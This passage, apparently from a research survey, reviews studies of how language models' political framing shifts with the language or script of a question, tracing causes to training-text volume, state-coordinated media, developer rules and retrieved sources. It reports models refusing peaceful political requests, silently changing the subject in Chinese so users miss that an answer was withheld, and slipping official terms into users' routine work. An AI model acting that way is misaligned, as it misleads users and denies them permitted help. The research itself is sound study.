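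| Model | Pairs that differ on the economic axis | Pairs that differ on the social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 | 31 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 36 | 28 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 44 | 53 |

In every model family, the largest model has more differing pairs than the smallest, although Qwen's social count drops from the 14B model to the 32B model. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models make finer political distinctions between languages.

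Their charts seem to show the opposite. The small Aya model's languages are spread across several quadrants of the political compass, while nearly all of the large model's are close together on the libertarian left. Both results can be true, because the test measures whether one language's scores are consistently higher than another's, not how much higher. If a larger model answers more consistently across different wordings, the test can detect smaller gaps. The count of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how different the answers are.

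Some gaps between languages are large, however. The small Aya model's Turkish answers fell firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant, while English answers leaned libertarian-left in nearly every model. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025) also found that the leanings of ChatGPT and Gemini varied across 14 languages.

### Languages with speakers on both sides of a border

Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi are spoken in both Pakistan and India, Pashto in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and Balochi in Pakistan and Iran. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested 13 models in all five languages. They adapted the 62 statements to Pakistani debates, such as those over blasphemy laws and religious minorities, and had native speakers verify the translations.

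The models wrote a full opinion on each statement instead of picking an answer. A classifier then judged whether the opinion agreed or disagreed with the statement, and how strongly. The score was the classifier's confidence multiplied by 10 for a strong view or 5 for a mild one, with a minus sign for disagreement. Mild agreement detected with 80% confidence would score 4.

Most models fell on the liberal left, with more authoritarian framing in the regional languages. The GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in the Pakistani languages. That shift is hard to interpret because the English version used the original statements instead of the adapted ones, so part of the shift may come from asking different questions.

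Each language had a single set of statements, written with Pakistan in mind. The Punjabi results therefore can't show what a Punjabi speaker in India would get, and the Pashto results reveal little about Afghanistan. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) also gives Pashto a single average score of 0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 1.48), which is compatible with neutrality. But a model could get such a score either by being balanced or by leaning one way on questions that sound Pakistani and the other way on questions that sound Afghan.

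### Russian, Ukrainian and 110 other languages

Early tests on Russia and Ukraine scored answers as right or wrong. For *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT and Bing Chat to judge whether political statements were true, false or borderline. ChatGPT was right 79% of the time in English, 70% in Russian and 68% in Ukrainian. If propaganda in Russian text had been the main cause of the errors, accuracy should have been lowest in Russian. A shortage of training text fits the order slightly better, though a two-point gap is weak evidence.

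Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot followed Russian censorship more closely in Russian. In a later study, *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues asked three chatbots that search the web 28 questions about Kremlin disinformation, including whether Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian in October 2023 and again in May 2024. In English, the share of accurate answers from Perplexity rose from 61% to 96%. Google's chatbot improved only in English and got worse in languages with less data, among which the researchers count both Russian and Ukrainian. Google had replaced the underlying model between the two rounds, so a result from one year may not hold the next.

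Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured sympathy instead of accuracy, with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The score for a language is

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements,

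on a scale from −100 to 100. A negative balance favours Ukraine.

Every language had a negative balance, including Ukrainian (−70.5), Swedish (−53.9), Russian (−45.0) and Mandarin (−42.7). The average for countries, based on their official languages, was −47.9, about three points from the Russian figure and more than 22 from the Ukrainian one. The gap between Russian and Ukrainian comes mostly from the models' unusually strong support for Ukraine in Ukrainian, not from unusual sympathy for Russia in Russian.

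The balances also correlate with international politics. Countries whose languages drew relatively more Russia-leaning answers tended to have publics with a better opinion of Russia (correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41). Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have spread each side's account into many languages and from there into training data, but did not trace any account through the data.

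A model's weak grasp of some languages could produce part of the same pattern. The least pro-Ukrainian balance, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic that has little text online. A model that only half understands two opposing statements will distinguish less between them, so its balance will move towards zero, which looks like sympathy for Russia on a map.

### Questions about China and Japan

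Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about political issues in China and the United States, in English and simplified Chinese. In Chinese, the model tended to criticise China less than the United States, and in English it tended to do the opposite. Its answers about China also varied more between the languages than its answers about the United States.

The test that 陳 described comes from the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026). In August 2026, its author, Jinnai Kazuki of the civic-technology group Code for Japan, asked nine models 15 yes-or-no questions about diplomacy and security, including whether the Takaichi government's view of history shows a revival of militarism. Jinnai asked each model every question ten times in each of three languages, Japanese, English and Chinese,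 and got 3,976 countable answers. Jinnai called an answer China-leaning if it matched a position published by the Chinese government or its media.

The share of answers that leaned toward China was 16.8% in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. Jinnai cautions that these figures do not measure error, since a China-leaning answer may be right or wrong, and that they do not show whether Beijing meant to influence the models. Furuta (2026) describes the results in detail in *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* ("Do AI's answers rest on China's claims or Japan's?").

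The averages combine very different models. Kimi and DeepSeek, both Chinese, exceeded 60% in Chinese. Namazu, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built on Kimi, reached 18.7% in Japanese, compared with 40.0% for Kimi. When Jinnai asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, Kimi denied them in nine of ten Chinese answers and refused to answer at all in Japanese or English.

The topic made an even larger difference. In English, at most 1% of answers leaned towards China on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, or on the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. On visits to Yasukuni, a shrine whose honoured war dead include convicted war criminals, 86.7% leaned towards China. In Furuta's podcast *日本は「土俵にいない」* (2026) ("Japan is 'not in the ring'"), Jinnai guessed that backing from an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps keep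 answers about the treated water stable, even in Chinese.

The sources the models cited varied with the subject and the language. In English, they cited Japanese government websites in more than 60% of answers on the Senkakus and the treated water, for which ministries maintain explanatory pages. They did so in only 2.2% of answers on the supposed revival of militarism, and 62.2% of all answers on that subject leaned towards China. But there is also an explanatory page on Yasukuni, and the models cited it in 24.4% of answers with no visible effect on which way they leaned. For questions in Chinese, 22% of the cited sources had addresses ending in ".cn".

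*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test by the company Vals AI in which models answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions in their own words. Most of the models, American and Chinese alike, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. The Chinese models also differed from one another. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models seldom refused and often endorsed official positions.

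An earlier study, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), found a smaller effect of language. Researchers asked four models about opposing countries in English, then in French, Russian and simplified Chinese, and the models seldom changed position. The language of a question therefore may not affect every model or every kind of question.

### What changes when the language changes

Translating a question changes several things at once. Gurgurov and colleagues name three possible causes of the differences they found: the wording of the translations, cultural assumptions in the training text, and unequal skill across languages. Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model what to refuse or handle with care, may also differ by language. That could be why Kimi refused to answer about Xinjiang in two languages and gave denials in the third. A model that searches the web may also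 find different documents in each language.

Only some of these causes can operate within one language, as the table shows.

| What may differ | Two languages | Two standards or scripts of one language | Two parties using one standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the question | Yes, through translation | No, if only the characters change | No, if both use the same words |
| The model's skill | Often considerably | Somewhat | No |
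| Text the model learned from | Largely separate | Partly separate | Mixed together |
| Safety training | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Documents found by searching | Yes | Probably | Only if the parties use different search terms |
| Clues to the user's country | Strong in Japanese, weak in English | Often strong | None |

The last row gives the best reason to expect similar effects within one language. Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue to the perspective they should answer from. To test this, Vals AI added a system instruction saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. With the language unchanged, some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A script or regional spelling could also indicate a country to a model, though less directly.

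Gurgurov and colleagues provide a second, weaker reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found patterns of internal activity that distinguished liberal from conservative texts in English. Artificially strengthening these patterns also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal patterns for politics in all these languages, and changing the language may only shift them in a liberal or conservative direction. Switching between standard forms of one language might do the same. However, they tested only one small model, and it gave more unusable answers in some languages after the intervention.

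The size of a gap between two languages does not predict the size of a gap within one. In Ko's test, NVIDIA's Bolt showed almost no gap between English and traditional Chinese but a large one between traditional and simplified Chinese. Conversely, if translation or weak skills in one language cause the whole gap between two languages, two groups of native speakers of the same language may still get identical answers.

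Cross-lingual studies are least informative about party divisions. When Democrats and Republicans ask the same question in the same words, the model can't tell them apart, so it will answer both from the same default. Their concern is which party that default favours, and comparing English with Turkish can't show that.

### How an average hides a split

Suppose a language has two varieties, and a model scores *a* on questions in one and *b* on questions in the other. If a share *p* of the test questions is in the first variety, the score for the language is

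*S* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Many combinations of *a* and *b* give the same *S*. Bolt scored +0.58 in traditional characters and +0.05 in simplified ones. An equal mix of the two would give Chinese a score of about +0.32, which doesn't reflect either group's experience. If 95% of the questions were in simplified characters, the score would be +0.08, and the answers readers in Taiwan get would barely affect it.

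Researchers often test only one variety of a language. Zhou and Zhang used simplified characters for Chinese, and Gurgurov and colleagues used European Portuguese. Their results are sound for those varieties, but the labels "Chinese" and "Portuguese" also cover people who use other varieties.

Chupilkin's country scores also hide splits because they depend only on official languages. Countries with the same official languages get the same score. French is the only official language of both France and Senegal, but France voted for the March 2022 United Nations resolution deploring the invasion, while Senegal abstained. Ukraine's score of −70.5 is based entirely on Ukrainian. Many Ukrainians speak Russian at home, and if they gave a model the statements in Russian, the average balance would be 25 points less favourable to Ukraine.

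Even a test of a single variety can hide a dispute among its speakers. Japanese people disagree about visits to Yasukuni, so an answer that Jinnai's measure counts as China-leaning may also match the view of one camp in Japan. The 16.8% for Japanese therefore includes some answers that many Japanese people would agree with.

### Do fixed answers measure anything?

Most of the figures above come from questions that models had to answer with yes or no, one of a few levels of agreement, or a number. One objection is that people rarely talk to a chatbot this way, so the answers may reflect the format more than anything users would see. Gurgurov and colleagues concede that forced answers may not capture a model's natural behaviour, and that the Political Compass is a Western framework. Models also do not always follow the format. Llama-3.1-8B gave unusable answers nearly sixty times as often in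 Russian as in English, so its scores in the two languages are based on different sets of answers.

The answer format can also change the result. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a comparison by Röttger and colleagues, in which two older models often gave neutral answers or refused when they had to pick an option, but expressed more right-leaning and libertarian views when they could write freely. Ozerov found that forcing current models to answer yes or no changed their results, sometimes substantially. The models also showed more awareness of being tested and reasoned about the expected answer.

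In the Vals AI test, models still gave more favourable answers about China in simplified Chinese than in English when they could write freely, so the language effect does not come only from forced choices. Its size is less certain. Ozerov reports that the gap between simplified and traditional characters was small in free answers but much larger in multiple-choice ones. Ko's result for Bolt came from yes-or-no questions, so although the direction of such a gap is probably real, the gap may be much smaller in a typical conversation.

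Free answers raise a different problem because they have to be scored. Vals AI scores a mixed answer as zero and lets readers choose whether to count refusals as neutral, count them as pro-China or exclude them. That choice matters a good deal for DeepSeek's model, which often refuses. Nadeem and colleagues used a classifier, whose mistakes in Balochi or Sindhi could look like a change in the tested model's politics.

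One advantage of forced choices between paired statements, which Ko and Chupilkin both used, is that they cancel out a model's general tendency to agree. The method works for comparing languages as long as the format affects them equally, but Ozerov's results for the two Chinese scripts suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

Some political choices appear only in tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Vals AI also gave the models routine tasks and found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Ozerov warns that such wording can end up in a user's work if nobody reviews it.

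## Why does a model end up with one side's norms?

A model that uses Beijing's terms for Taiwan in a routine document may have picked them up from web pages, from examples its developer supplied, or from an article it just looked up. The output looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by studying one stage of a model's development at a time. Their results suggest that spelling and everyday words mostly follow the amount of text written in each standard, while framing depends more on who writes about the disputed subject and on rules that developers add after pretraining.

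### American English, a default without a dispute

English shows how a default can form without a political motive. For *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, researchers traced 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms through the main stages of building a model. They began by counting both forms in six collections of text that developers use for pretraining. The American share for a pair is

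*P* = *f*(American) / (*f*(American) + *f*(British)),

where *f* is how often the form occurs. If "color" appeared 80 times and "colour" 20 times, the share would be 80%.

| Stage | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | American share of spellings in six collections | 73% (Wikipedia) to 87% (books) |
| Pretraining text | American share of vocabulary in the same collections | 61% to 75% |
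| Post-training text | American share of 28.9 million matching forms in 21 public datasets | 76% |
| Tokens | Tokens needed for each form | Usually fewer for the American one |
| Prediction | How improbable a model finds each form when both have equally many tokens | British form less probable in all ten models |
| Output | Variety used when the prompt names none | Mostly American |

Word lists miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so the researchers also scored whole texts. They split each text into sequences of two to five words and looked up how often each sequence occurs in American and in British books. A sequence four times as common in American books gets log₂ 4 = 2 points on the American side. They then multiplied the points by a weight, the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. Here the weight is 3/5, so the sequence adds 1.2 points to the American total.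 They classed each text as American or British according to which total was higher. This method correctly identified 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, and it classed 72% to 80% of the text in each pretraining collection as American.

Developers could correct such an imbalance in post-training, but the public datasets mostly repeat it. All 21 favour American forms, with shares ranging from 65% to 90%. Among the types of data, the share is highest (87%) in examples that teach a model which of two answers is safer. A developer who uses these examples to make a model safer therefore also trains it a little further towards American English.

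Tokenization gives the more common spelling a further, smaller advantage. The software that splits text into tokens usually keeps common strings whole and breaks up rare ones, so a spelling that was rare in the text used to build that software may take two tokens while the other takes one. But the models also preferred American forms when both forms had the same number of tokens, so token counts can't be the whole explanation.

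The last stage is the product around the model. ChatGPT and Claude both list "English (US)" as a main English setting. This label presents US English as the normal standard, much as word processors with Bokmål menus once presented Bokmål to Norwegian pupils who wrote Nynorsk. The label is only weak evidence of what the model writes.

The imbalance runs in the same direction at every stage, so these measurements can't show how much each stage contributes. Finding out would require rebalancing one stage, retraining the model and comparing the results. Still, like the Portuguese results, the measurements make volume a plausible explanation for the mainland words in answers for Taiwan, though Kawasaki's results for Spanish showed that volume isn't the only factor.

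### What a language label hides

Developers sort web pages by language before training, and they can balance only the categories they have defined. They would have to count spellings to find that most pages in a collection labelled "English" are American. Labels can also be wrong. If software files Serbian pages in Latin script under Bosnian, as it did for HPLT 3.0, a developer who adds "Bosnian" pages to help Bosnian users will partly be adding Serbian ones.

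In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models, and found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

FineWeb separates Serbian by script. State media supply 7.0% of the Latin-script pages and 5.1% of the Cyrillic ones, and nearly all of these state media pages (95.5% and 99.9%) come from government-controlled outlets. Choosing one script over the other would therefore do little to avoid government-controlled news. For Chinese, Li and colleagues give a single figure of 0.2% that doesn't separate simplified from traditional characters, so the comparison that would matter most to Taiwan can't be made.

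State media can also support a small standard without controlling its politics. Independent public broadcasting supplies 7.7% of all Nynorsk web pages in the collection, one of the highest shares for any language. The amount of Nynorsk a broadcaster publishes now also affects what models learn from.

### State-coordinated text in the training data

The volume of training text can explain why a model prefers 視頻 to 影片 for "video". It explains less about why an answer describes China's political system in the Communist Party's terms, since people write about that system in many ways. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined one possible cause, state-coordinated media, in six linked studies. The term means news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it.

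The first study compared 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human readers checked pairs just above this threshold and judged that at least 86% involved copying.

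More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents with keywords for political leaders and institutions, but stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. Scripted language is therefore most common in the texts from which a model learns how people write about the Party and its leaders.

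Only 12% of the documents that matched this language came from known government or news addresses. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Many of the documents shared only some passages with the official articles. A developer who excluded every state news site would therefore remove only a small part of the scripted language.

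This also helps explain why Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is so much lower. They counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for the text anywhere. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which matches Li and colleagues' result, though the match is partly luck because the two teams used different collections and lists of sites.

CulturaX is public, but companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so for the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models' output. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models continued with the other ten. For example, a model exactly completed a phrase that lists the Party's "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds".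 Near-copies also counted if the number of edits needed to turn them into the original was less than 40% of the text's length.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official slogans, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. In CulturaX, the openings of the slogans had more possible continuations than those of the ordinary phrases, which suggests that the slogans were not easier to guess. Repetition more likely explains the high rates, since models memorise text more readily the more often it appears in their training data.

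### What happens when a model reads more of it

Scripted text could be in the training data without changing a model's answers, so the third study tested its effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an older free model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining three separate versions of it. They trained the first on scripted news and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages, after removing anything resembling state-coordinated media.

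The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents and gave every copy the same post-training, mostly in English. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama that had received only the post-training. The win rate is the share of a copy's answers that GPT-4o judged more favourable, so 50% would mean no change.

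After the model was trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, the judge rated its new answer more favourable in nearly 80% of comparisons. The unscripted news and the web pages also raised this win rate, but by less. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show the kind of change involved.

| Extra training text (64,000 documents) | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government |
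| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, Chinese socialism is a form of democracy |

One of the paper's reviewers objected that companies train their models on a vast mixture that includes scripted news alongside neutral and critical text, while this small model was trained on almost nothing but state media at the end. Waight and colleagues conceded that they could not reproduce commercial training, and noted that text used late in training probably has more influence than text used early. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, which rules out a quirk of one model but doesn't answer the objection. The experiment shows that scripted text can have this effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

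When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. This hints at a remedy, since post-training in a language may weaken what a model has absorbed from that language's news, even if the examples aren't about politics.

### How mainland text reaches answers in traditional characters

Waight and colleagues used several other languages and scripts to ask the version trained on scripted news the same questions about China. The scripted articles were in simplified characters, but the change spread most strongly to traditional Chinese. It was also strong in Japanese and weaker in Korean.

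This order matches how many tokens each of them shares with simplified Chinese. The reform of the 1950s left many characters unchanged, and computers encode those characters the same way in both scripts. Xi Jinping's name is 习近平 in simplified Chinese and 習近平 in traditional, so the last two characters are identical. "Communist Party" is 共产党 in simplified and 共產黨 in traditional, so only the first character is the same. When training changes what a model predicts after 近平, some of that change applies whichever script the surrounding text uses.

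Traditional and simplified Chinese also share their grammar and most of their words, so this result alone wouldn't prove that tokens matter. Japanese is better evidence because its grammar is much closer to Korean than to Chinese, but it uses many Chinese characters while modern Korean uses few. The stronger effect in Japanese is hard to explain without shared characters.

The result means that writing in traditional characters only partly protects a user in Taiwan from mainland framing. Even if a company excluded every mainland page written in traditional characters from its training data, the framing of simplified pages could still appear in traditional answers.

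This result is compatible with Ko's finding that NVIDIA's Bolt answered very differently in the two scripts, because the experiments measured different things. Waight and colleagues trained a model on mainland news, without adding news from Taiwan, and measured how far its answers in each script shifted. A commercial model also learns from Taiwanese and Hong Kong pages in traditional characters, which can shift its answers the other way. Nobody has published the reverse test, which would train a model on Taiwanese news and then question it in simplified characters. The influence may work in both directions, but there is far more mainland text.

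### Do commercial models show the same pattern?

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each answer was originally in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, on other questions.

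Waight and colleagues then tested four systems on a larger set of questions, using models to judge the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was larger for each developer's stronger model, and the American developers' post-training had not removed it.

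The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable. In a small sample of conversations about Chinese politics, about 30% of users asked for information or an opinion, and nearly half asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, so a model's framing can end up in an essay under the user's name.

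In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries. For each country, they asked roughly 134 questions about its leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable to those in power than the answer in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference or a slight tendency the other way.

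The audit covered only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that the researchers could connect a language's text to one government's media. That rule is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes many divided communities that share a language, such as speakers of Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Portuguese is included as the language of Brazil, so the results don't cover Portugal.

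Serbia is in the sample only because the researchers counted Serbian as a separate language, a long-disputed classification. If they had treated Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin as one pluricentric language, no country would have had the required 70% of its speakers.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats its phrasing, and works in a language with little training text that is spoken mostly in its own country. A smaller state that shares its language with a larger one fails at least the last condition. If they are right, Taiwan's government could repeat its own terms as consistently as Beijing does and still have less effect on a model's Chinese.

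### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that companies had essentially retired these models by the time the paper appeared, after almost a year and a half of review, so the researchers repeated the main audits on models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Messing, one of the researchers, reports that every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, including China, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

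Two changes in method make it risky to compare the sizes of the old and new results. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the researchers now leave out any question that a model refused in either language, but the paper included refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result reflects only the questions it answered. Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the memorised state-media phrases. But *Memorization Evidence* shows that the researchers gave these models different instructions and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which may explain some of the increase.

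### Could the cause be culture?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. A model trained on both groups' writing would then give more favourable answers in Chinese even if no official had scripted an article. Waight and colleagues' results give this some support, since training Llama 2 on ordinary Chinese web pages also made it more favourable to China.

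Culture does not easily explain why scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news on the same topics from the same years. Both came from Chinese newspapers, and the main difference was whether the government had written the script. General goodwill towards the government also does not explain why commercial models can recite the second half of official slogans. They must have learned the slogans from official text or copies of it.

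The comparison across countries is weaker evidence. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from free ones in wealth and in how much text exists in their languages, and either could affect a model's answers. The researchers tested one alternative, that models are more positive about politics in some languages. They asked models in each language about the United States and China instead of the home country, and the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. This makes a general difference in tone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that people in some unfree countries really like their governments.

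State influence and culture are also hard to separate in principle. The "ordinary" Chinese pages had passed through censorship, which removes critical text and leaves no text to match. The people who wrote them had learned about politics from state schools and state news. They can be sincere and still use vocabulary that comes from the Publicity Department, the Party body that scripts the news. If so, treating ordinary pages as the cultural baseline understates the state's influence.

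Comparing the two sides of the Taiwan Strait controls for some cultural differences, because they share a written language and much of its literature. But people in Shanghai and Taipei hold different views about sovereignty, and would probably write different things about it even without scripted news. The evidence indicates that state-coordinated text contributes to the gap, but does not yet show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from that text.

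A model can end up with one side's norms without anyone planning it. Waight and colleagues believe that the Chinese government has so far influenced models indirectly and unintentionally, since it wrote most of its scripted news for human readers. They worry that governments will now have a reason to write for models as well.

### Rules that developers add afterwards

Chinese regulations from 2023 also require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A company can do this by teaching the model during post-training to decline certain requests, or by putting separate filters around it.

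In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such rules in ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. They kept each political request the same and changed only the country in which it was set. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign democracy or a fictional country. General caution about politics would not explain this difference, since it would apply equally to all three settings.

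The models also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed a view, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Researchers had already found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship, which targets posts that could bring people together more than posts that criticise officials. But the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company facing penalties for permitting too much has little reason to copy the state's finer distinctions.

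When questioned in Chinese, the models tended to change the subject instead of openly refusing. A count of refusals would miss this, and users may not realise that a model has withheld an answer.

These experiments can't prove that the regulations caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training text and in other choices their developers made. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which of these produced the pattern. They also found the difference between China and other settings in open-weight models. If the restriction is in a model's weights, every copy has it, including one that a company in Taipei runs on its own computers. Further training may weaken the restriction, as the lower share of China-leaning answers from Sakana AI's version of Kimi suggests.

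One way to tell a developer's rules from the influence of training text is to see whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question. Text in one language should affect answers in that language most, whereas a developer can apply a rule everywhere. *Cross-Model Audit* describes a comparison that makes both visible. The researchers entered nine models in two languages each, for 18 entries, and had judges choose the more favourable of two answers many times over. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model then gives each entry a strength *s*, such that

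*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*).

An entry with strength 4 would beat one with strength 1 in four out of five comparisons. Because all the entries share one scale, we can see when a model favours China equally in both languages. Comparing only its Chinese and English answers would show no gap.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to this case. Messing reports that it ranked first for favourability to China in both languages and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. Earlier results for Chinese models are mixed. Huang and colleagues found anti-American framing in DeepSeek-R1, most commonly in simplified Chinese. Ko found that Alibaba's Qwen took the same position on Taiwan's status in both scripts, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not. Evidently, both rules and training text can affect a Chinese developer's model.

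### What a model looks up

When a model retrieves web pages, its framing also depends on which pages it can open. In a memo on state media and chatbots, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) points out that prominent Western news sites often charge readers, while state media are free. Chatbots need sources that their users can read, so they frequently link to state media.

Li and colleagues found that, among pages from state media in English web crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold after 2024, as publishers opted out of crawling. These figures use a 2025 classification that counts the US government's foreign broadcasters as government-controlled. Under a 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media still account for only about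 0.2% of pages on the English web, but they may make up a larger share of the results when someone searches for news on a territorial dispute.

One side of a dispute can publish far more than the other. Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from Russian government-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most subjects connected with Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements. Russian articles describe the peninsula as having "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones describe it as "annexed" by Russia. The amounts were much closer in the two countries' own languages.

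To see whether such articles change a model's answers, Li and colleagues used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The questions, written in the claimants' languages and in English, asked which country a territory belongs to. Four models from 2024 answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media articles. The researchers checked the answers against Wikipedia and compared them across languages.

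Answers diverged most when each question came with English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russia's English-language news for a question in Russian. For Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command-R, the relative gap in accuracy between the controlling country's language and the other claimants' languages exceeded 100%. Articles that governments wrote for foreigners had a stronger effect than those they wrote for their own citizens. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the English articles were more one-sided or whether text in English had more influence on the models.

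Mixing articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent between languages. But these answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, which was the standard for accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable authority on who owns disputed land.

No one appears to have repeated this experiment within one language, with questions in simplified and traditional characters. The search method would matter. A search for exact words would tend to keep the two scripts apart, because a page about the 台湾地区领导人 ("leader of the Taiwan region") doesn't contain the word 總統 ("president"). Li and colleagues instead used software that matches texts by meaning. With that kind of search, someone in Taipei who asks about the president could get an answer based on an article about the "leader of the Taiwan region".

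## Do models entrench the side they favour?

Models entrench a side if their output gives it a lasting gain in its share of usage or belief. A model that writes 視頻 for a reader in Taipei may annoy that reader without having this effect. People who fear entrenchment usually have one of three things in mind. Readers might pick up the model's words and keep using them on their own. They might adopt the opinions that go with its framing. Or the model's text might go online and train later models, which would shift the written record toward one side even if no reader changed. Good evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other two.

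### Whose words do people end up using?

The claim about usage has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that text written with a model's help drifts towards the model's variety, which a comparison of assisted and unassisted texts would show. The strong version is that people keep using the model's forms when they write or speak without it. Testing this requires samples of their unassisted language, preferably recorded months after they used the model.

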